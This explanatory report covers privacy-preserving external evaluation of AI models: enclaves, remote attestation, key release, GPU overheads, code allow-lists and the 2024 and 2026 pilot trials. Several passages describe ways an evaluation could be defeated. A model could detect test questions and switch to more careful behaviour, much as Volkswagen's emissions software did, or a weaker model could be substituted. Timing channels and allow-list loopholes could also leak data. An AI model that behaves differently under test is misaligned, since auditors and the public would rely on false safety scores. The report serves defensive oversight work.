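# Sharing AI model access and evaluations verifiably between developers and auditors who do not trust each other

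## What do developers and auditors each need to protect and to prove?

In an external evaluation, an auditor tests an AI model that another organisation, the developer, has built. The developer owns the model and its weights, the trained numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The auditor, which may be a company, a nonprofit or a government institute, supplies the questions and the scoring method. Governments and companies use the results when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Engineers and cryptographers are building ways for the two parties to run such a test without showing each other their material, and for both to get evidence that the test was genuine.

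A 2024 trial illustrates what each side needs to protect. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, supplied a set of biology questions, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, supplied a model. OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, set up a machine on which the model could answer the questions without the institute seeing the weights or Anthropic seeing the questions. In this rehearsal, the questions came from a public dataset and the model was GPT-2, which is also public, as Beers and Toner (2025) explain in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

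If the test questions and the model weights had both been real secrets, each party would have had a lot to lose. Probing questions about biological weapons contain information that a government does not want in a company's logs, and they lose their value as a test once the company can train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. A thief who copied the developer's weights would avoid that cost and could run the model without the company's safeguards.

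How much an auditor can find out depends on its access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets it inspect or alter the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes. Grey-box access allows part of this. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even slightly more than black-box access is useful. An auditor who sees the probability the model gives to each possible next word needs fewer repeated runs to reach a reliable score. But these probabilities can also help an outsider work out undisclosed details of the model's architecture, so developers hesitate to release them.

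The version of the model matters as well as the depth of access. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal conceals what the model could do. It also asks to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. Developers most want to keep these versions from leaking.

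### Four demands

Discussions of secure evaluation tend to run together four demands:

- Secrecy of the model: the auditor learns nothing about the weights or the developer's code beyond what the parties agreed.
- Secrecy of the test: the developer does not learn the questions or, where the auditor wants this, the method of scoring.
- Proof of the run: the score comes from the agreed test, complete and unaltered.
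- Proof of identity: the model that answered is the one that the developer named.

An arrangement can meet some of these needs but not others. If the institute's questions and Anthropic's weights go into a sealed computer that neither party can read, both secrets are safe. But Anthropic could still have loaded a weaker model that knows less biology, and the institute would then have an accurate score for the wrong model. Anthropic could also prove that a particular model answered all the agreed questions, while its engineers read every question. The institute would then need new questions for the next model.

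Bucknall and colleagues use a case from the car industry to show why a developer needs to prove which model an auditor is testing. Volkswagen installed software that recognised official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and that weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer could deceive an auditor more easily. It normally knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it could connect the auditor to a different version.

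Both parties benefit from proof of how the evaluation was run. The institute wants to know that nobody dropped questions or edited answers, and Anthropic wants to know that the institute ran the agreed test and did not use the session to extract information about the model.

### What the usual arrangements leave exposed

Most external tests of proprietary models go through an API, an online service that lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. This keeps the model secret because the weights stay on the developer's servers. But the developer can read the auditor's questions, and the auditor cannot see how the developer handles them or produces the answers, so the auditor has to trust the developer on both.

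A no-logging agreement strengthens that promise. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a commitment to keep no record of what those customers send. The AI Security Institute lists non-logging guarantees as one way for auditors to protect their tests. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify one. Proving that no copy exists would require inspecting every server, backup and debugging tool the questions might have passed through. The auditor could claim damages for a breach of contract, but only if it could detect the breach. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) add in *Double Blind Evals* that questions could slip into later training data by accident. To guard against such leaks, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and kept their fully private set away from commercial APIs.

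The remaining option is to give the auditor the weights. This is already the normal way to run a private test on an open-weight model, which anyone may download. With a proprietary model, the questions stay on the auditor's machines and the auditor can look inside the model, but the developer now depends on the auditor's security. The AI Security Institute says it protects sensitive material with regular penetration tests, need-to-know access, and code names for companies and testing exercises. Few auditors could match that, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. Even an auditor that has the weights, and so knows exactly what it tested, must still take the developer's word that customers get the same model.

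### The argument for mutual privacy

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using four sets. P_D is the information the developer wants to keep private, and R_A is the information the auditor requires from the developer. P_A is the information the auditor wants to keep private, and R_D is the information the developer requires from the auditor. There is a privacy problem if P_D ∩ R_A is not empty, meaning the auditor needs something the developer wants to keep private. There is a mutual privacy problem if P_A ∩ R_D is also not empty.

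A developer needs to protect information such as the model's architecture, training data and internals. An auditor needs to protect its questions, which the developer has no obvious need to read. But Bucknall and colleagues argue that the developer does need assurance that the auditor stays within agreed bounds and guards whatever it learns. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the auditor work, which reveals the questions. Keeping the questions private therefore requires a way to assure the developer without letting it watch.

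They also hold that an auditor may need to hide its methods and metrics as well as its questions. If a developer knows that the auditor will measure only the share of true cases a classifier catches, it can tune the classifier to flag nearly everything, which raises the score but makes the classifier worse.

Bucknall and colleagues criticize researchers for working mostly on the developer's half of the problem. One proposal they review lets auditors run many kinds of query on a private model but requires the developer to read and approve all the audit code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was done correctly while revealing nothing else about its secret inputs, but both assume that the developer sees the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance in practice to bargaining power, since external evaluation is voluntary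 and a developer that dislikes the auditor's terms can decline to take part. Their criticism dates from early 2025 and applies somewhat less now, because Trask and colleagues, many of them at Google or OpenMined, designed their 2026 pilot around hiding the auditor's prompts from Google.

One objection to secret tests is that outsiders cannot judge their quality. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could vet auditors, or that secrecy could vary with the sensitivity of the subject. Secrecy may also make the audit worse. After an early audit by ARC (now METR), Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give auditors more access and information, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort. The AI Security Institute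 likewise wants regular technical discussions with the developer's staff about the model and its safeguards, but wants to avoid revealing its full testing method.

### How much damage do leaked questions do?

The auditor's main fear is contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, so that the score reflects memorization. Google DeepMind (2026) compared it to students seeing the exam paper in advance. Trask and colleagues cite three studies to show that the problem is serious, but each study's finding is narrower than their summary of it.

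*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that approximately half of 31 models may have learned from the training parts of two public sets of mathematics problems, each of which also has a test part. Developers may legitimately use the training parts. Doing so makes comparisons unfair but does not leak the test, although the result has been summarised as strong evidence of leakage. Xu and colleagues compared how well each model predicted the original text with how well it predicted a paraphrase, then checked whether that gap was wider for the training part than for the test part. They report signs of leaked test questions as a possibility in many models. The small model Qwen-1.8B, for instance, correctly completed every sampled passage in 25 problems from one of the test parts. They also caution that their measure "does not imply cheating".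 An auditor cannot count on catching a leak afterwards, because the difference between the two parts can vanish if both leaked, and one of the two metrics needs probabilities that are usually unavailable for closed models.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's test scores change with the number of copies of the test in its training data. The researchers trained language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 mathematics problems. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about as badly as models trained on none, and scores jumped at around a hundred copies. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the test rather than learned mathematics. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect. However,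 these models had at most 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the experiment concerned pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For the largest model, a hundred copies made up about 2% of the training text, a far larger share than one auditor's questions would occupy in a commercial model's pretraining data.

Leaked questions could do more harm in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. The most relevant experiment is in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Developers who serve their own models to the leaderboard can collect every prompt that visitors send them. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model twice, once without Arena data and once on a mix that was 70% Arena data. The Arena data raised the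 model's win rate against a fixed rival from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate set of Arena-style questions, even though the training prompts only resembled those questions. The model's score on a general knowledge test slipped slightly.

Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues' finding that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, which raises the problem of selective reporting. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gains from luck alone. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model as a check, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's variants, so they cannot show that Meta published its top scorer. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They also found no guarantee that the version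 on the leaderboard matches the one the developer sells through its API, so proof of identity is missing too. Even if every test met all four demands, developers could still report selectively unless someone recorded how many tests took place.

None of the three studies documents a developer taking an auditor's confidential questions from its logs and training on them. The reasons for keeping the test secret are that an auditor could not tell if this happened and that questions on some subjects, such as biological weapons, are dangerous in themselves.

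### Hashes, keys and signatures

Three cryptographic tools recur in nearly every attempt to meet the four demands.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and with a sound function nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches. Before the test, the institute could add a long random number to its question file, hash the file, and give Anthropic the string. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the questions and confirming the guess by hashing it. In a later dispute, an arbiter could hash the file again to see whether the institute had changed the questions. Anthropic could likewise publish the hash of its weights to identify an exact version without disclosing anything about how the model works. However, the hash gives no evidence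 of which file was running when the model answered the questions.

In public-key encryption, the owner of two matching keys publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. This protects the institute's questions in transit, but an ordinary model cannot answer an encrypted question, so the question has to be decrypted on the machine where the model runs. With an API, the developer controls that machine.

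A digital signature uses the same kind of key pair in the other direction. The holder of the private key computes a signature from the hash of a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this holder signed exactly this message. A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. If Anthropic signs a declaration that the model with a certain hash produced certain answers, the institute still has to trust that the declaration is true, although Anthropic cannot later deny having made it.

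### Where the trust goes

One solution is to have something that neither party controls do the unlocking and signing. The 2024 trial used an enclave, a hardware-isolated, memory-encrypted environment that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Its signing key is rooted in the chip. Bucknall and colleagues also consider a neutral intermediary who sees both parties' material and tells each only what it needs to know.

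Either way, the institute and Anthropic need not trust each other, but both must trust someone else. If they use an intermediary, they must trust that person or organisation. If they use an enclave, Trask and colleagues write, they must trust the cloud operator and the chip's manufacturer, who would have to collude to break the guarantee, and must also rely on the software inside the enclave having no serious flaws. The exchange helps an auditor only if those other parties are independent of the developer. In the 2026 pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud that hosted the test, and operated the service that checked the enclave's signed report.

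## How does an enclave prove what it is running?

An auditor sends its questions to an enclave on a machine it cannot see, in a data centre that somebody else runs. The machine could be an ordinary server with software that imitates an enclave. Remote attestation lets the auditor rule this out before it sends anything. The chip signs a report on the software it has loaded, and the auditor checks the signature and the report's contents. The developer can run the same check before it sends the weights.

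The chips are server processors that can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that shares a physical server with others. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Normally the hypervisor, the program that creates and manages virtual machines, can read everything inside them. When the feature is on, the processor blocks that access.

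### From the chip's secret to the signed report

At the factory, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. According to Trask and colleagues, the chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secrets leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, a forger can sign reports that look genuine.

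When an enclave starts, the chip generates a separate key for encrypting its memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models, so the processor decrypts data as it reads them from memory and encrypts them again when it writes them back. An operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

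Memory encryption keeps the operator out, but the auditor still needs to know what is inside. The software loads in layers: firmware, then the core of the operating system, then the programs that start and manage applications, then the application itself. Each layer measures the next one, by hashing it, before handing over control. A common way to store the results is a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite:

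R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(next layer))

Here H is the hash function, R is the value in the register, and ‖ means joining two strings. Suppose the operator swaps in an operating system that copies every question to a log. The firmware adds that system's hash to the register before the system runs, and no one knows a practical way to then bring the register to the expected value. To hide the swap, the operator would have to corrupt the firmware too, but the layer below has already measured the firmware. This chain of measurements continues down to code that the chip's manufacturer controls.

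The chip then signs a report containing the measurements and a nonce, a random number that the auditor supplies and uses only once. The auditor accepts the report only if it contains that nonce. Otherwise the operator could replay a report from last month, when the machine was running the approved software.

The report also contains a temporary public key, which the auditor uses to set up an encrypted connection. The enclave creates this key and the matching private key at start-up, and only the software described in the report holds the private key. If the report did not include the public key, the operator could pass the auditor a valid report from a real enclave and route the auditor's connection to a different machine.

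All the layers and the hardware beneath them form the trusted computing base, and a flaw in any of them can defeat the protection. A measurement records what the machine loaded, which may differ from what it does later. In an example from Trask and colleagues, an enclave's operating system allows remote login, so an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the report. A suitable operating system therefore supports no keyboard, screen or remote login, and its applications can send out little or nothing.

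### Why a measurement needs a reproducible build

Suppose the AI Security Institute receives a report with a valid signature and a measurement it has never seen before. The institute knows that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software and would notice if that software changed, but it does not know whether the software sends the institute's questions to the developer.

The institute could answer that by reading the source code, but only if it can connect the code to the measurement. With ordinary builds, two people who compile the same source often get files with different hashes, because the build tools insert dates, folder names or version details. A reproducible build removes these variations, so the institute can compile the published source itself and compare the result with the report. An auditor without the staff to do this can rely on any rebuilder it trusts. Trask and colleagues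 point out that a single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

Their own test of a Gemini model fell short of this standard. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements of the operating system the test used, and outsiders have validated its build process. But outsiders cannot rebuild the individual versions, because each build requires private signing keys.

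Google's own service checked the report in that test, but customers of Google Cloud's Confidential Space can now have Intel verify the environment instead, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, June 2026). This makes the check independent of the cloud operator, although Intel is then vouching for its own chips. Changing the verifier does not solve the problem with the builds.

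Only the chip's manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, the processor's microcode and the firmware of its security processor, because their source is closed. Trask and colleagues accept this because users must already trust the manufacturer, which signs the attestation. They add that the chip ties its signing key to the firmware version, so an operator cannot pass off old firmware as new, and an auditor can refuse anything below a chosen version. The manufacturer also supplies identical firmware to every customer, so an operator cannot target one user with a special version.

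That last argument applies to a dishonest cloud operator, but not to a mistake or deliberate weakness that the manufacturer ships to everyone.

### One verification as a checklist

Suppose the institute wants to send biology questions to an enclave that uses both a processor and a GPU, the type of chip that runs large models. The institute sends a nonce, receives the reports, and runs the checks below. It releases the questions only if every check passes.

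| Check | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| The signature on the processor's report leads back to the manufacturer's certificate. | The report may come from ordinary software posing as a chip, or someone may have altered it. |
| The manufacturer has not revoked the certificate. | The manufacturer no longer vouches for this key, perhaps because it leaked. |
| The firmware is at or above the minimum version. | The operator has missed a security update, and a known flaw may expose the enclave. |
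| The report contains the nonce that the institute just sent. | The operator may be replaying an old report. |
| Debugging is off. | The enclave may be genuine, but the operator may have a way to look inside. |
| Every measurement matches the institute's own rebuild. | At least one layer differs from the code the institute reviewed. |
| The GPU's report passes the same tests and shows that its protections are on. | The questions and weights could reach a GPU whose memory the operator can read. |
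| The public key in the report is the one securing the connection. | Someone may be relaying a genuine report while reading the traffic on another machine. |

A routine operating system update changes a measurement just as a hidden logging tool would, so a failed check does not prove cheating. The institute cannot tell from the hash which of the two happened, so it has to get the new source code, review the changes and rebuild the software. This kind of work takes up much of the effort in practice. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed their tests more than the computing did.

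Even if all the checks pass, they do not verify the model. The weights are usually loaded as data after the software has started, so the start-up measurements do not cover them. The software inside the enclave also has to hash the weights and report the result.

### Releasing the key to the weights

The developer can use the same checks to protect the model's weights. It encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted file to the machine, and keeps the decryption key on a separate server called a key broker. The broker releases the key only to an enclave whose attestation matches conditions the developer has set. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes this arrangement and an alternative in which the enclave generates its own keys.

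The guide also cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that state-backed thieves might target. The report's conditions include protection against physical attacks, audited code, and an encryption key that the enclave generates and stores.

The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, sets out how a key release should work. OPAQUE designed it for customers who want to run a developer's model on their own infrastructure, but a developer would face the same risk in sending weights to an auditor's data centre. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the exchange runs as follows:

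1. The protected software asks the key broker for a single-use challenge, which serves as the nonce.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the developer requires it, produce attestations that tie together the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary key for this particular launch.
3. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this launch of the software can open it. If anything differs, it sends no key.

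The developer can also withdraw access later if the conditions change, most simply by refusing the software's next request for a key. An enclave that already holds the decrypted weights could keep using them until it stops or checks in again, so the developer would also want the measured software to enforce a time limit.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, as a reproducible build should.

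The public demo tests much less. It runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Help Net Security explains that passing all 91 shows a developer that the code follows its own rules, but the developer still has to test the actual machine. Even on real hardware, the broker cannot distinguish a valid signature made by the chip from one made by an attacker who had extracted the chip's key.

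Other companies sell similar arrangements. In March, Corvex (2026) announced one that protects the key handover with encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers, because the weights might still be valuable when such machines exist. The press release gives no test results.

Key release controls who can start the model, but after that the developer depends on the enclave's software. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, which describes a similar key broker, notes that a bug in the approved application could still leak the weights. It also notes that the machine's operator can refuse to run the software or shut it down, so in an audit, whoever hosts the test can cut it short.

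### Extending the enclave to GPUs

An enclave on the main processor is too slow for a large model, so the protection has to extend to the GPUs. These are separate devices, so the weights and questions have to cross a cable or circuit board to reach them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that someone could use the GPUs' debugging and performance-measuring features to get around the protection.

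They describe two solutions. One treats a GPU without security features of its own as an extension of the processor's enclave. The other builds isolation, encryption and attestation into the GPU, as NVIDIA has done since the H100. With such a GPU, either the GPU decrypts the data, or the processor's enclave decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the GPU. If the enclave decrypts the data, the processor holds the weights in readable form, so the auditor and developer need to check both chips.

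NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, much as Intel and AMD do with their processors. Its attestation service compares the GPU's signed report and the processor's measurements with a list of known good values. The enclave receives secrets such as the decryption key only after this check. Auditors who want to avoid NVIDIA's service would need to verify the GPU's report themselves, and they would still depend on NVIDIA's certificates and firmware. Using a GPU therefore adds a second chip manufacturer to the trusted computing base.

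The number of GPUs in one enclave depends on the GPU generation and the cloud provider. Google offers H100 enclaves only on a machine type with one GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The Gemini test used this machine type. NVIDIA says that with Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, an enclave can span up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, and that the hardware encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between them. In June 2026, Google also had enclaves in preview with a smaller Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000.

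Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential mode also disables NVIDIA's detailed timing and profiling functions, which engineers normally use, or makes them unreliable. NVIDIA did this because precise timings could reveal what the GPU is processing. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on the GPU's debug mode for some of their measurements, so a verifier should check whether debug mode is on.

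### How much speed does the protection cost?

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead in their Gemini test at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and did not measure it.

Wang and colleagues, of Mozilla's Anonym, ran two open models on the machine type used in the test and found a larger loss of speed. Total tokens (words or pieces of words) generated per second fell by about 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17.5% for one with 30 billion. Their paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower, protected speed. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause, and they warn that results from two models on one GPU may not apply to other set-ups.

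NVIDIA's own figures for the newer B300 are lower. With a 397-billion-parameter model, confidential mode reduced output per GPU by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on text length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA used software it had helped adapt for confidential mode.

Asad and Grunseid's experiments help explain why the figures vary so much. They work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but may have a commercial interest in showing that the technology is practical. They ran each workload twice on the same machine with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether the protections were on. With the protections on, well-configured software generated text about 1% to 3% more slowly, while standard software was 30% to 40% slower.

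Much of the loss comes from the way the processor sends work to the GPU. It issues many small instructions, and each one has to pass through an encrypted channel. This raised the time per instruction from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test with a common program for running models, each step of text generation needed about 185 instructions:

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

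The measured time per step rose by almost the same amount, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of this added time by recording the whole sequence and sending it to the GPU as one instruction. In an artificial test built to isolate the effect, this cut the protected run from 2.41 times the normal duration to 1.04 times.

The GPU also loses time waiting for each new token to travel back to the processor. This wait slowed standard software by 34% to 39% on a model with 8 billion parameters. With modified software, the loss almost disappeared in one series of tests and reached at most 6.5% in another. Those tests used a different model, with 72 billion parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software. The results still suggest that the gap between the H100 and Blackwell results could be partly due to software, not just the GPU generation.

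When a model is spread over several GPUs, the encrypted traffic between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. This overhead was about 3% in Asad and Grunseid's main test on eight GPUs. It was larger for short answers, at 14.4% for outputs of 256 tokens compared with 1.1% for 2,048 tokens. Many AI tests use multiple-choice questions with very short answers, so the overhead in an audit could be at the high end of this range.

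Even so, a loss of 14.4% would lengthen a ten-hour test to less than twelve hours. An auditor can easily tolerate that for a single evaluation. The slowdown matters more to a developer that wants to serve all its customers from enclaves, because it would affect every request.

Confidential mode would also slow the further training that some auditors want. Training on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer in this mode, and 24% longer with a more compact number format. Either slowdown is acceptable for a short experiment.

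### Models that need many machines

Model size is a harder limit than speed. Each B200 GPU has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so an enclave with eight of them has roughly 1,460 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes if it stores each parameter in one byte, which leaves some room for the text it is processing. At two bytes per parameter, it needs 2,000 gigabytes and does not fit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, so only some of them would fit in one eight-GPU enclave.

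A developer could shrink a large model by storing its parameters less precisely. But the auditor would then be testing a slightly different model from the one customers use, unless customers also got the compressed version.

The alternative is to spread the model over several machines, but this is difficult in confidential mode. Data centres normally let GPUs in different machines exchange data directly over the network. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so the data must go from the GPU to its machine's processor, across to the other machine's processor, and on to the second GPU, with encryption along the way. That path is slow. In one of their tests, the speed of copying data from the processor to a GPU dropped from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. That is fast enough for loading the weights, since it would fill a B200's memory in under a minute. But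 a model spread over several machines has to exchange data continually as it generates text, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much the slower path would delay it.

Verification also becomes more complicated, because every machine has its own chips and produces its own reports. One unprotected machine could expose part of the weights and the intermediate results of every question. The auditor and developer would have to check every machine and make sure that each one connects only to others that have passed. NVIDIA's design leaves applications to secure the network connections between them, so the enclave's software would have to do this.

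Trask and colleagues tested Gemini Flash Lite on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so their result does not show whether the method would work for the largest models. They name large clusters of H100 or B200 machines as their next milestone.

Hardware makers are working on a standard called TDISP, which would let GPUs and network cards join an enclave directly and exchange data without the detour. Asad and Grunseid expect it to restore direct transfers between machines, but the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet available on the system they tested. Customers can expect a smaller step first. In October 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave said it intends to offer NVIDIA's third-generation confidential computing on its Rubin GPUs, beginning with selected servers. The system it named, the HGX Rubin NVL8, again has eight GPUs.

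## How can a test run when neither side sees the other's material?

Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who want to rent a machine without trusting its owner. A hospital that analyses patient records in an enclave chooses all the software inside it, so it only has to worry about the cloud's staff. In an evaluation, the auditor's questions and the developer's weights both have to be readable inside the enclave, so each party also has to worry about what the other's software will do with its material.

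Trask and colleagues use a classic cryptography puzzle to explain how an enclave can serve two customers instead of one. Two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave that runs a short open-source program, which waits for two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Before sending a balance, each millionaire checks the chip's signed report to confirm that the enclave is running only this program. It does not matter who started the enclave, because both can run the same check. Cryptographers call a joint calculation on private inputs secure multi-party computation.

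The program has to shut down after one answer. If it accepted more numbers, one millionaire could enter a series of false balances and halve the possible range of the other's fortune each time. Thirty comparisons would reveal any fortune below a billion dollars to the nearest dollar. The parties to an evaluation likewise have to agree on both what the program calculates and how often it may run.

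The program also cannot check whether the balances are true. Similarly, an enclave can keep the weights secret without verifying that they belong to the right model.

### Approving code that nobody may read

The millionaires can both read the whole program because it contains no secrets, but in an evaluation the code itself is often confidential. The developer's inference code, which runs the weights, shows how the model is built and how the company makes it run fast. The auditor's scoring code may show what the auditor is looking for. If each party approved the other's code without reading it, the developer's program could copy the questions out of the enclave, and the auditor's program could copy out the weights.

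Trask and colleagues propose a way around this. They point out that even the most secret program consists of small, ordinary steps. For example, a developer might write its inference code as a long series of calls to functions in PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library. These functions add, multiply and rearrange arrays of numbers. Anyone can read them, so the trade secret is in how the developer combines them.

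The developer can show the auditor most of its code and redact the rest. A tool called syft-restrict, from OpenMined, checks that the redacted lines only call functions on an agreed allow-list, which contains nothing that can open a network connection. The list can include a function that adds two arrays, for example, but not one that starts a server. The auditor sees the unredacted code and the tool's confirmation that the redacted lines only call functions on the list. The auditor can hide its own scoring code in the same way, provided that the functions on its list cannot expose the developer's intellectual property.

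This argument holds only if no function on the list can send data out and the redacted code can do nothing except call those functions. If both conditions are met, the auditor can be confident, without having read the redacted code, that it will not send the auditor's questions anywhere.

### Ways around an allow-list

Adding two arrays is easy to judge, but other functions are less clear. A function that saves a file doesn't use the network, but another program might later upload the folder, so Trask and colleagues also rule out functions that write to such places. An error message can contain the data that caused the error, and the enclave might pass the message to its operator. A function that loads a saved model might also run instructions stored in the file.

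Confining the redacted code to the list is also difficult. Most machine-learning code is in Python, where a program can assemble a function's name while running and then call it. A tool that only reads the code beforehand could miss that call, so it has to reject any line whose effect it cannot determine.

Someone therefore has to vet both the list and the tool, but Trask and colleagues do not assign this job to an independent body. An auditor could do it, since the machine-learning libraries are open source, but the libraries are large and change with every release. An auditor without programmers available would probably rely on OpenMined, which also supplies the software that runs the evaluation.

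Information can also leak through the result. If the developer receives any output from the run, its redacted code could hide pieces of the auditor's questions in that output. The parties can prevent this by sending the result only to the auditor. Protecting the weights is harder, because the auditor has to receive the result. A score with many decimal places or a long text answer could contain a small piece of the weights, so the developer needs a limit on how much information each result may contain.

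Even with a perfect list, information could leak through timing. Redacted inference code could do unnecessary multiplication whenever a question contains a certain word, and the machine's operator could detect this from how long the answer takes. At one bit per answer, a test of 1,000 questions would give the operator 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. That is far too little to copy the questions but could be enough to reveal their subject. The developer could exploit this only if it ran the machine or had help from whoever did.

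Finally, an allow-list does not ensure that a model answers test questions as it would answer ordinary ones. The model could use the same functions it needs for ordinary work to detect a test question and switch to more careful behaviour, much as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. The score would then be wrong even though the auditor's questions stayed secret.

### From mock assets to shutdown

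PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for working with data the user cannot see, manages the exchange of code and approvals. OpenMined developed it for more than AI evaluations. The case study *OpenMined*, on the British government's website, describes how, in an earlier project that ended in 2023, the nonprofit installed its software at LinkedIn and DailyMotion and gave four outside researchers access to study the platforms' recommendation systems.

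Trask and colleagues describe an evaluation with PySyft as follows:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, the auditor prepares its questions and scoring code, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them rents a GPU enclave, pays for it, and starts it with a suitable operating system, drivers and PySyft.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed report and checks it.
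4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its material for the other to download and work with.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with redactions if it wants them.
6. Each party reads the other's code, along with the confirmation from syft-restrict, and sends its approval to the enclave.
7. Once the enclave has both approvals, it runs the code and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed when they submitted the code.

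The enclave then shuts down, and its software removes anything that remains.

An auditor has to write code that works with a model it cannot examine. A mock model accepts the same inputs as the real one and returns made-up outputs in the same format, so the auditor can find mistakes in its code before the real run. The developer can likewise practise on a mock test with invented questions. The parties can skip this step when the model uses a standard interface.

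In this procedure, the real weights and questions enter the enclave before either party has approved the other's code, so PySyft has to prevent any code from running until both have approved. The 2024 trial used a safer order, in which the material entered the enclave only after both approvals.

PySyft also lets the parties attach rules to a piece of code. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, part of the software's documentation, gives examples of a rule that ties the code to a particular dataset and a rule that allows it to run only once. A run-once rule would stop a millionaire from using the halving trick. The documentation presents these rules as an addition to manual review, so a person still has to read the code.

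Older versions of PySyft relied heavily on that person. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code without checking it for dangerous operations or properly isolating it. The 2026 pilots used a later version, 0.10.

### The 2024 trial

The trial with Anthropic and the UK institute tested whether two organisations could complete such a procedure together. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how each organisation ran its own PySyft server for its material. The enclave was on a third machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Microsoft and NVIDIA provided the services that checked the attestation, so neither Anthropic nor the institute controlled that step.

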